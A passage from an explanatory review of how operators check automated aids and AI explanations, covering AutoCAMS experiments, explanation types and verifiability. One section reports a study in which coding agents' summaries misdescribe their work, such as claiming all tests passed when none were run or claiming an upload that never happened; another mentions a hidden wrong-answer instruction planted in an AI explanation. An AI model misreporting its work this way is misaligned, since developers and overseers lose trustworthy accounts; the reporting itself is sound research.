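This is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*λk*). The best interval still depends on reliability, but only as the inverse square root of the fault rate, so if faults become four times rarer, she should look half as often.

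Reliability stops affecting how often an operator should check only if something else fixes the interval, such as a requirement to catch every fault. If a gauge shows each fault for ten seconds and the operator must not miss any, she has to look at least every ten seconds, whether faults come once a minute or once a month. A small enough penalty for checking has a similar effect on the choice about a single route. If looking at the map carried a penalty of 1 instead of 5, it would be worthwhile in both fog and clear weather, and the operator should check a planner that was right 95% of the time as often as one that was right 70% of the time. Bagheri and Jamieson's result is plausible for tasks of these kinds, but it does not follow that an operator who is free to weigh the burden of checking against the harm from errors should watch a very reliable system as closely as a poor one.

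When Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others but became more efficient over time. If growing trust had been making them complacent, they should have become less efficient. The finding counts against the usual account that operators gradually become complacent as automation keeps succeeding, though it doesn't rule out that these people trusted it too much from the start.

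### What people checked in AutoCAMS

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin studied how operators check automated advice using AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system controls oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically, but valves leak or stick and sensors fail. When something breaks, an alarm comes on, and an automated aid names the cause and suggests a repair. The participant decides whether to order that repair. Meanwhile, she has to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

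Tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds, so the researchers can see what she checks. Since they know which readings confirm or refute each diagnosis, they can compare the readings she opened with the ones she needed. They took the idea of using such a standard from Moray and Inagaki, but the researchers' standard specifies only what a complete check requires, not whether it is worth the effort.

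In an early experiment with 24 participants, 21% followed a wrong diagnosis. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) then had 23 engineering students work with a diagnostic aid for 100 minutes. The aid handled most of the 14 faults correctly, but it raised no alarm for two and misdiagnosed the last. Before the misdiagnosis, the students had opened an average of 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis. 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis. Those who caught it had been opening 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for the others.

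Half of these students had also experienced missed alarms in training, while the rest had only heard that failures were possible. The first group checked the system more often while the alarm was silent, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14. At the first missed alarm of the main session, 18% of the first group failed to notice the fault, compared with 80% of the second. At the second missed alarm, the rates were 18% and 22%, so the second group had learned almost as much from a single missed alarm as the first had from training.

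The students with experience still checked diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others and followed the wrong one about as often. Earlier work by the group had found the reverse pattern, in which wrong diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses more closely but not to watch the system more while the alarm was silent. People can evidently keep separate expectations for two functions of a single aid, so an operator who has learned to watch for one kind of failure may be no better prepared for another.

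*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two larger experiments. The first had 56 students in four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault by hand. The second received diagnoses from an automated aid, the third also received a list of actions to take, and in the fourth the aid carried out the actions itself once the participant confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly in a row and got the nineteenth wrong.

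During the 18 correct diagnoses, participants opened 93.5% of the readings they needed for a full check. The 60% from the earlier experiment is not comparable, because it includes readings that were useful but not necessary. In the 2012 experiment, too, participants opened fewer of these optional readings over time, while their use of the necessary ones stayed level. Manzey and colleagues regard this as an improvement in strategy, which seems right, because a reading that adds nothing to *d* isn't worth even a small *c*.

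The amount of checking also fell as it became more laborious:

| What a full check required | Share of the necessary steps taken |
|---|---|
| Two readings | 97.6% |
| Three or four readings | 93.1% |
| Two readings and two test interventions in the system | 91.1% |

The checking rule predicts this direction, since a higher *c* should lead to fewer checks. It is harder to say whether the participants skipped too many. They received a flat €70, so an error meant some extra work in the simulation but no loss of money, and nobody can put their *L* and *c* on the same scale.

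On the hardest faults, most of the skipped checks were in the group whose aid also carried out the repair. Most of these participants opened the readings but left out the test interventions. They also ordered a repair sooner, after 20.9 seconds on average compared with about 28 for the other two groups with an aid, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses. An older experiment with much the same task found the opposite, with participants spending more time on checking when they had the most automated aid. There, the aid always waited for a fixed period before acting so that the operator could veto it. Operators could check during the wait with almost no delay, and they gained nothing by confirming quickly. Manzey and colleagues point to this difference, and it fits the rule well.

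### Looking without taking in

Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, even with more than 90% of the necessary readings open. Those readings unambiguously contradicted the diagnosis, and 13 of the 14 people who worked without an aid identified the fault correctly. The three kinds of aid did not differ significantly in how many people followed the wrong diagnosis.

Seven of the 18 had skipped something they needed. The other 11 had opened every necessary reading and still ordered the wrong repair. A record of clicks shows whether someone opened the data, but not whether she used them. Skipping a reading saves effort at some risk. Someone who opens it without taking it in spends the effort and still runs the risk, and she probably believes that she has checked.

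People who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had during the correct diagnoses, while people who missed it kept to their usual pace and showed no sign of having noticed anything. In the earlier blocks, the two groups had spent about the same time per reading. Noticing the contradiction may have caused the extra time, rather than the other way around, since anyone who sees a number that doesn't fit will stop to look again.

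They might instead have seen the contradiction and decided that the aid knew better. To separate the two possibilities, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 88 students, and stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the participant had opened and what these had shown. Eleven people had followed the diagnosis:

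| What the 11 participants had done | Number |
|---|---|
| Left out at least one necessary reading | 6 |
| Opened all of them but could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |
| Opened all of them, reported the contradiction and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Three of the four people in the middle row said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, but it had been much too low. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

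Manzey and colleagues compare this with inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at. The comparison is reasonable, but four people is a small sample, and a question asked after the decision tests memory as well as perception. A participant who had just confirmed a diagnosis might have misremembered the reading to match it, or might have glanced at the number and read it as the one she expected. In either case, the evidence was on her screen and did not affect her decision.

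Only one of the 11 weighed the evidence and knowingly sided with the machine, and he could not give a clear reason. Most people who followed bad advice in these experiments did not know that it conflicted with the data. This differs from the usual picture of overtrust, in which an operator sees the conflict and gives the aid too much credit.

The proportion of errors that followed a complete check varies a good deal between the experiments, as does the error rate itself:

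| Experiment | People with an aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened all the necessary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74% | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 43% | 61% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 12.5% | 45% |

With the same simulation and similar students, the error rate ranges from one in eight to three in four. Part of the spread comes from experience, because half of the people in the last row had already seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis. Among those who hadn't, the rate was about 20%, still far below 74%. None of these figures is a safe estimate for a real control room.

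In the checking rule, *d* depends on the operator as well as on the information. The readings in the first 2012 experiment were always enough to expose the error, but only 24 of the 42 people with an aid caught it. Counting those who skipped a reading, that gives a *d* of about 0.57 in practice. An operator who assumes that her checks catch everything will overestimate their value. In the route planner example, she would value a check in clear weather at 5 instead of 2.5 and might keep making it out of habit, with less and less attention.

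### Whether trust reduces checking

The obvious explanation for poor checking is that operators come to trust an aid that keeps succeeding, and so check it less. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier report on the experiment with 88 students, describes this as a feedback loop. Each correct diagnosis raises the operator's trust, and she checks a little less. Since the aid is usually right, nothing bad happens, and she learns that checking less is safe. Other researchers have called this "learned carelessness". A failure starts a second loop in the opposite direction, which Reichenbach and colleagues expected to be stronger.

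To test this, the researchers varied how many correct diagnoses came before the final wrong one (5 or 20) and whether the session also began with a wrong one. As they expected, people who had already seen a wrong diagnosis followed the final one less often (two of 44) than people who had not (nine of 44).

The evidence for the first loop is much weaker. Among people who had never seen a failure, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks of the longer session, but the share of necessary readings they opened did not fall significantly. A longer run of success did not lead to more errors either. Six of 22 people followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, compared with three of 22 after twenty, though these numbers are too small to show that a longer run reduces errors.

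Trust and checking also changed differently after an early failure. Trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking did not drop back as trust recovered. Over the whole session, participants who saw the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who did not. This is consistent with the checking rule if checks took so little effort that they were worth making whether trust was high or low. A simpler possibility is that everyone had been told to check every diagnosis, and a failure in the first few minutes persuaded people to take the instruction seriously.

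A two-hour session may also be too short for carelessness to develop. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects normally take months or years to appear.

Other experiments on monitoring have found that people who report more trust in a system tend to monitor it less effectively. This correlation between people may arise because those with more trust look at the system less often, or because they look just as often but take in less, which counting looks would not detect.

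Eye tracking can measure how much operators check more accurately than mouse clicks, because an operator may open a reading without looking at it. According to Manzey and colleagues, pilots in a 2007 eye-tracking study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, run in a flight simulator, looked at the indicator showing the flight management system's mode and still made a mode error, misjudging what the automation was doing. So even a full record of a pilot's gaze can overstate how well she is monitoring, and a finding that trusting operators look as often as sceptical ones would not prove that trust is harmless.

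How operators respond to a failure may be more informative than how often they check for one. Another study that Manzey and colleagues cite found that expert pilots paid more attention to the relevant cues when a failure was present, and that more attention to those cues was associated with more accurate decisions. The participants who caught the wrong diagnosis in AutoCAMS behaved similarly. For the first 18 faults, their checking looked like everyone else's. They differed only at the nineteenth, when they stopped to look at a reading that did not fit.

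## What an explanation can and cannot tell an operator

The operator of the route planner can ask the software to explain its route instead of opening the map. Suppose that in fog, something in the explanation looks wrong on half of the bad routes (3 of 6) and a tenth of the good ones (1.4 of 14 on average). If something looks wrong to her, the chance that the route is bad rises from 6/20, or 30%, to 3/4.4, or 68%. If nothing does, it falls to 3/15.6, or 19%. If such signs were equally common on good and bad routes, the chance would stay at 30% whether or not she saw one, and reading the explanation would not help her judge the route.

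### What explanations contain

Whether an explanation can look different on a bad route depends on what it contains and on what went wrong. Suppose four of the planner's routes are bad for different reasons:

- The planner assumed a full battery, but the drone has only a 60% charge.
- The planner used an obstacle report from the previous evening, and a crane has gone up since.
- The planner underestimated the headwind, so the drone will run out of charge.
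- The drone's cameras cannot pick out power lines in fog, and the planner takes no account of visibility.

A prominent scheme for sorting the content of explanations comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) bases its model, known as SAT, on the three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain those predictions are.

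The levels of situation awareness build on one another, but an operator may not need every level of the SAT model. Chen and colleagues think an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome (levels 1 and 3). They also do not expect transparency to always raise trust, because showing an operator more about an unreliable system should make her trust it less.

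Explanations can also compare the output with an alternative, give a confidence figure or describe the system's known limitations. Each kind of content suits some of the planner's errors better than others:

| Content | Could expose | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Current state and plan (level 1) | The battery, if the display includes the assumed charge | The wind and the fog, because the route looks normal on the screen |
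| Reasons (level 2) | The crane, if the reasons include the age of the obstacle report | The fog, because visibility played no part in the reasoning |
| Projected outcome and uncertainty (level 3) | The wind, if the display includes the forecast and a range for the charge on arrival | The fog, and the battery if the display leaves out the starting charge |
| Contrast with another route | The crane, if the old report affected only one of the two routes | The battery, because both routes start from the same charge |
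| Confidence | Errors on routes that the software rates as doubtful | The battery and the crane, because nothing in the software's data looks wrong |
| Known limitations | The fog, if the designers knew about the problem | The battery, and which of the foggy routes are bad |

The fog is especially hard to find from the planner's reasons because they include only the factors the planner evaluated. The operator is unlikely to notice that visibility is missing unless she already knows it matters.

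A statement of uncertainty is more useful if it shows where the uncertainty comes from. The National Academies committee lists several sources: the data may be old or contradictory, the software may misclassify what they show, its forecast may be wrong, or the chosen action may not have the desired result. If the planner predicts only that the drone will arrive with 5% to 35% of its charge, the operator can't tell whether to check the wind forecast or the battery.

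Explanations that contrast one action with another are shorter because they leave out parts of the full answer. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes software agents that can answer the question "why did you do X instead of F?" In the paper's example, an agent takes its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. The full answer to why it took its own card has six parts, including its goal of getting kitchen coffee, the fact that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of her office, and its preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. The answer to why it took its own card instead of someone else's has only two parts: it had its own card, and it prefers to use that one.

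The contrastive method leaves out the goals and conditions that the two options share, along with whatever earlier steps depended on, because the question implies that the person accepts them. People usually want this, but an operator who asked why the drone will follow the river instead of the motorway would learn nothing about the battery. Winikoff tested the answers on people and found some evidence that they preferred the contrastive ones. Giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

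In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) distinguish a confidence figure from information about uncertainty in the surroundings. A warning that fog may slow a vehicle concerns one of the inputs, and the operator still has to work out how it affects the advice. A confidence figure applies to the advice itself. If the planner showed 95% on every clear-weather route and 70% on every foggy one, its figures would be perfectly calibrated, and the operator would learn from them to treat the two kinds of weather differently. But all 20 foggy routes would show the same 70%, so the figures could not help her pick out the six bad ones.

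In an experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 131 students chose between uncrewed vehicles using software advice that was right 75% of the time. About half also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. These students accepted less of the low-confidence advice, but they rejected correct advice as well as incorrect advice, and overall they used the advice no more accurately than the other students.

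An operator needs to learn a system's known limitations only once. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, give the example of a factory robot that can lift parts of up to 10 kg but cannot sense whether a person is in its workspace. A sentence about fog in the planner's manual would be just as useful, although the operator would still have to check all 20 foggy routes to find the six bad ones. Designers can list only the limits they know about, and the National Academies committee warns that a system may be unable to detect when it has reached the limits of its abilities.

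### Three conditions for revealing an error

The right kind of content isn't enough. For an explanation to reveal an error in a particular output, three things generally have to be true:

- It reflects what the system actually did. Researchers call such an explanation *faithful*.
- It covers the part that went wrong.
- The operator can test it in the time she has.

The diagnostic value *d* depends on whether the explanation is faithful, whether it covers the fault, and whether the operator spots the fault. Suppose the planner's reasons are faithful on 90% of bad routes, faithful reasons cover the fault half the time, and when they do, the operator tests them and spots the fault 60% of the time. Then *d* is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27. Making every explanation faithful would raise it only to 0.30, while covering the fault every time would double it to 0.54. Much of the technical work on explanations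 aims to improve faithfulness, which in this example would raise *d* the least.

Explanations that cover more take longer to read. Some are long accounts of everything that went into a decision, which the National Academies committee, borrowing a term from other researchers, calls "soliloquies". An operator with a minute per route may never reach the line about the obstacle report. A short explanation avoids this problem but leaves more out.

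### What coding agents report about their own work

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes the developer a short message about what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) compared these messages with records of what the agents had done.

The data come from SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with agents on their own code. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the sessions. The logs contain 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command. The software around the agent records these calls as they happen, so the logs do not depend on the agent's account of its work.

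A language model divided each final message into claims. Simple rules matched claims that named a file or a command to entries in the log, and a model handled most of the others. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then counted the actions that no claim referred to. Across the 5,115 sessions with both a message and a log, the messages referred to 9.4% of the actions on average.

They also gave a model only the message and asked it to list the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running commands. They scored each list against the log using F1, which combines how much of the list was right with how much of the log it covered. The average score was 0.20 out of 1, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the "action surface". No human readers took part, so the score is only a guess at how much a developer could reconstruct.

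Both numbers mainly reflect how short the messages are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message had four claims, each of which could match only one action. Four claims can cover at most 7% of the actions in a session of that size, and even if all four were correct, the F1 would be only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13. A developer doesn't need to hear about every file the agent opened. *d* depends on whether the messages leave out or misdescribe the actions that went wrong.

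The evidence on that is thinner but more worrying. One message claimed that all tests passed, although the agent had only searched through the test files and never run them. Another claimed that the agent had uploaded its changes to the shared repository, but the log showed no upload. A hand check of 99 claims found support in the log for only 36. The sample was drawn from claims that the simple rules could not match and was selected by a model's verdicts on them, so the proportion among all claims may be quite different. The model had marked 66 of the same 99 as supported, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from its count for the whole collection.

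The messages were also less faithful when the agent departed from its plan. When an agent followed its plan, its message tended to resemble the log, but the further it departed, the more its message resembled the plan instead (a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions). Departing from the plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so these were not necessarily the sessions with the most mistakes.

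A developer could not use a sparse message as a warning sign either. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions missing from the messages was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

A developer who doubts that all tests pass can run them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help with individual decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer in this way.

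Their main example is a maze. The AI gives a yes-or-no answer about whether a path connects the entrance to the exit, and a person decides whether to accept it. If the answer is only "yes", she must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also highlights a path, she can check in a few seconds whether it goes through a wall. Many hard problems in computer science also have solutions that take very long to find but little time to check.

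A path that reaches the exit proves the answer right, even if the software found it by a method that has nothing to do with the explanation. Fok and Weld therefore consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision, although they accept that faithful explanations may help people understand a system over time. This seems right, and it limits the first of the three conditions. An explanation has to be faithful if the operator uses it to judge the system's reasoning, but not if it gives her evidence about the answer itself.

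Even in a maze, a highlighted path lets people verify only some answers. A path that runs into a wall does not prove that the maze has no way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit doesn't help much. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. The route planner's task is closer to the simple maze. A route only has to be safe and within the battery's range, so the operator doesn't have to rule out every alternative.

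Unlike the path through the maze, most explanations that researchers have tested show which features of the case influenced the AI, for example by highlighting words in a film review that it has classified as positive or negative. Fok and Weld describe a review that starts by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighting may accurately show what influenced the AI, but a reader who looks only at the highlighted words will accept a wrong answer. The AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer. The reader may then reject the answer, and even if she doesn't, she has to work it out herself and saves no time.

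To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the pair also did better than either alone when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence.

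Fok and Weld made this split themselves when the results were already known, and knowing that an explanation helped makes it easier to decide that it allowed verification. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), one of the five successes, provides more direct evidence. Its experiments varied the effort and benefits of engaging with a maze task, and found that explanations reduced overreliance in some of the conditions. The researchers interpret this as people choosing whether to engage with an explanation based on how much effort it takes and what they gain.

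### How the argument holds up

If an explanation persuades people without letting them verify anything, it should improve their decisions when the AI is right and worsen them when it is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people more likely to follow the AI even when it was wrong. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on medical diagnosis that fits the prediction well, covering 3,855 decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and made their decisions worse when it was wrong.

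*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with other kinds of support in three experiments with university students. Two of the experiments used RAVEN puzzles, in which people choose one of eight panels to complete a grid of shapes.

In one of the puzzle experiments, explanations of the AI's answers raised students' confidence but not their accuracy. The 27 students answered each puzzle on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation of it. Their accuracy was 37.0%, then 49.8%, then 48.8%. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

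The other puzzle experiment had 100 students in five groups of 20, one of which worked without AI. Each student solved ten puzzles, and in the other four groups the AI was wrong on four of them. Students who read a fluent explanation by a language model corrected 13 of the AI's 80 errors (16.2%), while students who saw the probability that the AI gave to each of the eight panels corrected 30 of 80 (37.5%). The difference across the four groups with AI was not statistically significant (*p* = .055). Different models also supplied the answers in these two groups, so the students did not face the same errors.

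Neither percentage quite measures *d*, because a student had to reject the AI's answer and then find the right one. Students without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so some of those with AI probably noticed an error but chose another wrong panel. Students who saw probabilities also accepted fewer of the AI's right answers, so their overall accuracy was only slightly higher, at 60.5% compared with about 57%.

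The third experiment gave 80 students questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, which require people to reason about a short written argument. The AI was again wrong on four questions out of ten, but this time the explanations did better than the probabilities:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Puzzles: right answers accepted | Puzzles: errors corrected | LSAT: right answers accepted | LSAT: errors corrected |
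|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Here the differences between the groups were significant. Students with the explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, well above the AI's 60%, although they left more than half of its errors uncorrected. No group worked without AI, but students who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, so students on their own would probably not have reached 72.5%. The probabilities were less useful than in the puzzles, perhaps because the language model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

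Cohen and colleagues suggest that the reversal may occur because people can compare a written explanation directly with a written argument, whereas they have to translate a written explanation of a puzzle back into shapes to test it. This fits the idea of verifiability, but the experiments also differed in the AI models and the quality of the explanations, so they cannot show which difference mattered.

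The LSAT result counts against one entry in Fok and Weld's list, which includes written reasons for logical reasoning questions among the explanations that do not allow verification. That entry comes from the study by Bansal and colleagues, and Cohen and colleagues gave one group of students the expert explanations from the same study. That group corrected 36.2% of the errors, compared with 27.5% for students who saw only the answer and 47.5% for those who saw the language model's explanations. How well people can verify an answer therefore seems to depend on how the particular explanation is written, as well as on the task and the type of explanation. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to measure how verifiable each explanation is before finding out whether it helps.

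In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a language model's answers to competition maths problems were right, sometimes with the model's worked solution and sometimes without. The students were no more accurate with the solution, although it should be an ideal aid to verification because a reader can check it line by line. They judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without it and 80.9% with it, a difference of about four judgements out of some 150.

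These students were good at maths and could evidently check most answers themselves. When language models had to judge the answers instead, without intermediate reasoning, the worked solutions raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. An explanation adds to *d* only what the operator could not have found without it. A route planner's reasons may be very useful to a new operator but add almost nothing for an experienced one.

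More capable systems do not necessarily give explanations that are easier to check. Using language models as judges, Zhu and colleagues found that the most accurate models tended to have the least verifiable solutions, mainly because the solutions behind their wrong answers were more convincing. Solutions became easier to verify with added information from outside the original, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same maths problem or, for factual questions, the results of a fact-check. Changing the style of the solutions or adding expressions of confidence did not help.

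### Whether the operator must trust the explanation too

An operator who doesn't know whether to trust a system's output seems to have no better reason to trust its explanation, since both come from the same system. A further explanation would have the same problem. Sanneman and Shah point out that a robot may be very good at recognising objects and much worse at explaining what influenced its decision or where it might go wrong. People therefore need to know both how well it does its job and how good its explanations are. If so, explanations cannot replace trust in the system, because operators must also decide whether to trust the explanations.

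The coding agents' messages show why this objection matters. A developer who believes an agent's claim that all tests pass relies on the agent both to write the code and to report the result. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty had much the same weakness, since it had no independent source to compare with.

The best reply separates its claim from the evidence for it. The definition of an explanation in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) requires both a hypothesis about what part of a model does and evidence that verifies it. The same separation helps with a single route. If the planner reports only that the route is clear of obstacles, the operator has to trust the planner. If it also links to the obstacle report, she can open the report and check its date. She then has to trust the people who compiled the report, but no longer the planner on this point. The developer can likewise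 check the log for the command that ran the tests.

Giving operators evidence to check works less well when the system selects the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found indications that explanations focused on evidence help people notice flawed arguments, but it warns that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive. A route planner, for example, might link to a recent obstacle report for the first half of the route and to nothing for the second half. The report would be genuine, but the operator would still be trusting the planner about everything it left out. An operator can check a complete path through a maze without that trust, but few real outputs come with evidence that complete.

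The objection is therefore right about trust in the system as a whole. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) argues that systems that can adapt to their surroundings will probably always be somewhat opaque and unpredictable, and that no set of explanations would change that. But an explanation with testable evidence can reduce how much trust a particular decision requires. If the obstacle report is from this morning and covers the whole route, the operator can stop relying on the planner about cranes, but she still has to rely on it about the battery or check the battery herself.

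## When operators ask for explanations, and whether their requests fit what is available

A link to the obstacle report helps the operator of the route planner only if she opens it, and she has to decide whether to open it before she knows what it says. She may skip a report that would have shown her the route was bad, or spend a minute reading reasons that could not have helped her detect a bad route.

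### What prompts a request

People tend to want an explanation when a system does something they did not expect. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, gave 33 people from several universities written scenarios about a kitchen robot. In their opening example, a user asks the robot to put used cups in the dishwasher, and the robot opens the dishwasher first, leaving the cups on the table. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. Assuming the researchers' equation used the ratings as 1 to 5, it predicts that 42% of people who rate their surprise at 1 want an explanation, compared with 89% of those who rate it at 3.

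The 33 participants gave 120 answers in total, and the analysis seems to treat these as independent, so the estimate is probably less precise than it looks. The participants were also only imagining the robot, and asking had no downside for them. But they largely agreed on what they wanted to hear. An explanation that named the circumstances behind the robot's choice, such as being unable to open the dishwasher with its hands full, scored 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness. Explanations that gave only the action scored about 1.5, and those that gave only the overall goal scored about 1.6.

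Surprise is a sensible reason to ask for an explanation, because an output that differs from what the operator expected is more likely to be wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The 283 people in the analysis were right on 65.5% of their first choices, and the AI was right on 73% of the cases. If the two made errors independently, the AI would be wrong 16% of the time when it agreed with the person and 41% of the time when it disagreed. The checking rule recommends less checking when the two agree, and participants took only about half as long over the suggestion and its explanation in those cases.

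One explanation also contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. The AI's suggestion in that task matched everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Explanations appeared automatically, so the study measured how much attention people paid to them, not whether they would have asked for them.

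Surprise is a less useful cue for requesting an explanation when an error looks normal. Suppose 12 of the route planner's 100 routes look unusual to the operator, and these include three of the ten bad routes. Each explanation takes her 5 units of effort, explanations reveal half of all errors, and each error she catches saves 100 units.

| How the route looks | Routes | Bad routes | Chance that a route is bad | Value of asking | Cost |
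|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 12 | 3 | 25% | 12.5 | 5 |
| Ordinary | 88 | 7 | 8% | 4 | 5 |

She should ask about the unusual routes and accept the ordinary ones, as surprise would lead her to do. But she then accepts seven of the ten bad routes without asking about them. The officers of the Royal Majesty faced a similar problem, because the ship's plotted position never looked unusual. To make questions about ordinary routes worthwhile, a designer would have to lower the cost of asking below 4 or make the explanations more informative.

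The effort of finding information can also stop people from asking about things that do interest them. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, studied 20 experienced players of StarCraft, a strategy game in which opponents build bases and armies at the same time. The players watched a 16-minute recording in pairs and tried to work out what one side was doing. The researchers told them that this side was an AI, but both sides were professional players. The pairs could pause, rewind, move around the map and open menus.

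They asked each other 202 questions. Of these, 73% were about what was happening in the game, and only 10% were about why a player had or hadn't done something. By the usual distinction, they mostly wanted transparency rather than explanations. About half of the "why" questions followed something unexpected. The percentages depend heavily on a few people, though, because two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the questions and one pair asked 13 of the 21 "why" questions. Professional commentators on two other matches also spent about half of their explanations on what was happening, which suggests that the general pattern is real.

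Finding answers could take a lot of work. One pair took seven steps through the buildings on the map to find out what a player was producing, when a menu would have shown it in two clicks. As the game became busier, pairs missed events that mattered to them. The two pairs that asked the most questions took 55 and 61 minutes to get through the 16-minute recording. Three other pairs hardly used the time controls except to pause, finished in 21 to 30 minutes and ignored many events. An operator of a live system can't rewind it, so if she makes few requests, she may be satisfied or may have missed the events she would have asked about.

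People who work in a team with an AI also have their own work to do while it explains itself. In *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels*, Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2024) had 44 people set up small computer networks in a simulator. Each participant moved the cables while an AI teammate, secretly a researcher following a script, configured the devices. In one exercise the teammate showed its commands and explained why it used them, and in the other it only announced when it was starting and finishing. Participants trusted the less explainable teammate more, with an average rating of 1.96 compared with 1.77, and also rated it more competent. Only 14% of them asked for further explanation.

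The trust result needs caution. On the paper's scale, 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree", so participants on average disagreed that either teammate was trustworthy. This is surprising, because the teammate was scripted to complete its tasks. If the survey had recorded strong agreement as 1, the finding would be reversed. Participants probably made few requests because the exercises were for beginners and most of them had some experience with computer networks. Their reported understanding of the teammate's actions did not differ significantly between the two versions.

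Twelve of the participants later discussed what they would want from such a teammate, and Hauptman and colleagues drew four factors from these sessions that determine a team's "need to know". Three of them fit the checking rule quite closely:

- **The AI's confidence in its decision.** Low confidence suggests a higher chance of error (*p*).
- **The complexity of the task, given what the person already knows.** An explanation adds more to *d* for someone who could not have spotted the error without it.
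- **Risk.** A mistake with serious consequences has a higher *L*.
- **The ability to go back and audit the AI's explanations.** This matters after the decision, when the team has to establish what went wrong and who is responsible, so a rule about whether to accept one output doesn't cover it.

The discussions also show that operators who want an explanation may not want it immediately. Participants wanted more written explanation from a more autonomous AI, largely so they could reconstruct its actions later. They did not want the AI to interrupt their work with things they already knew.

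### Three reasons for wanting to know

People seek information for reasons besides making better decisions. In 2020, the psychologist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that people value information according to whether they expect it to help them act, how they expect it to make them feel and whether they expect it to improve their understanding of the world. Each of these values can be positive, negative or zero. The operator of the route planner might open an explanation because she could still change the route, or because she is curious how the software weighs wind against distance. She might also avoid it because she doesn't want to learn how close yesterday's flight came to a power line.

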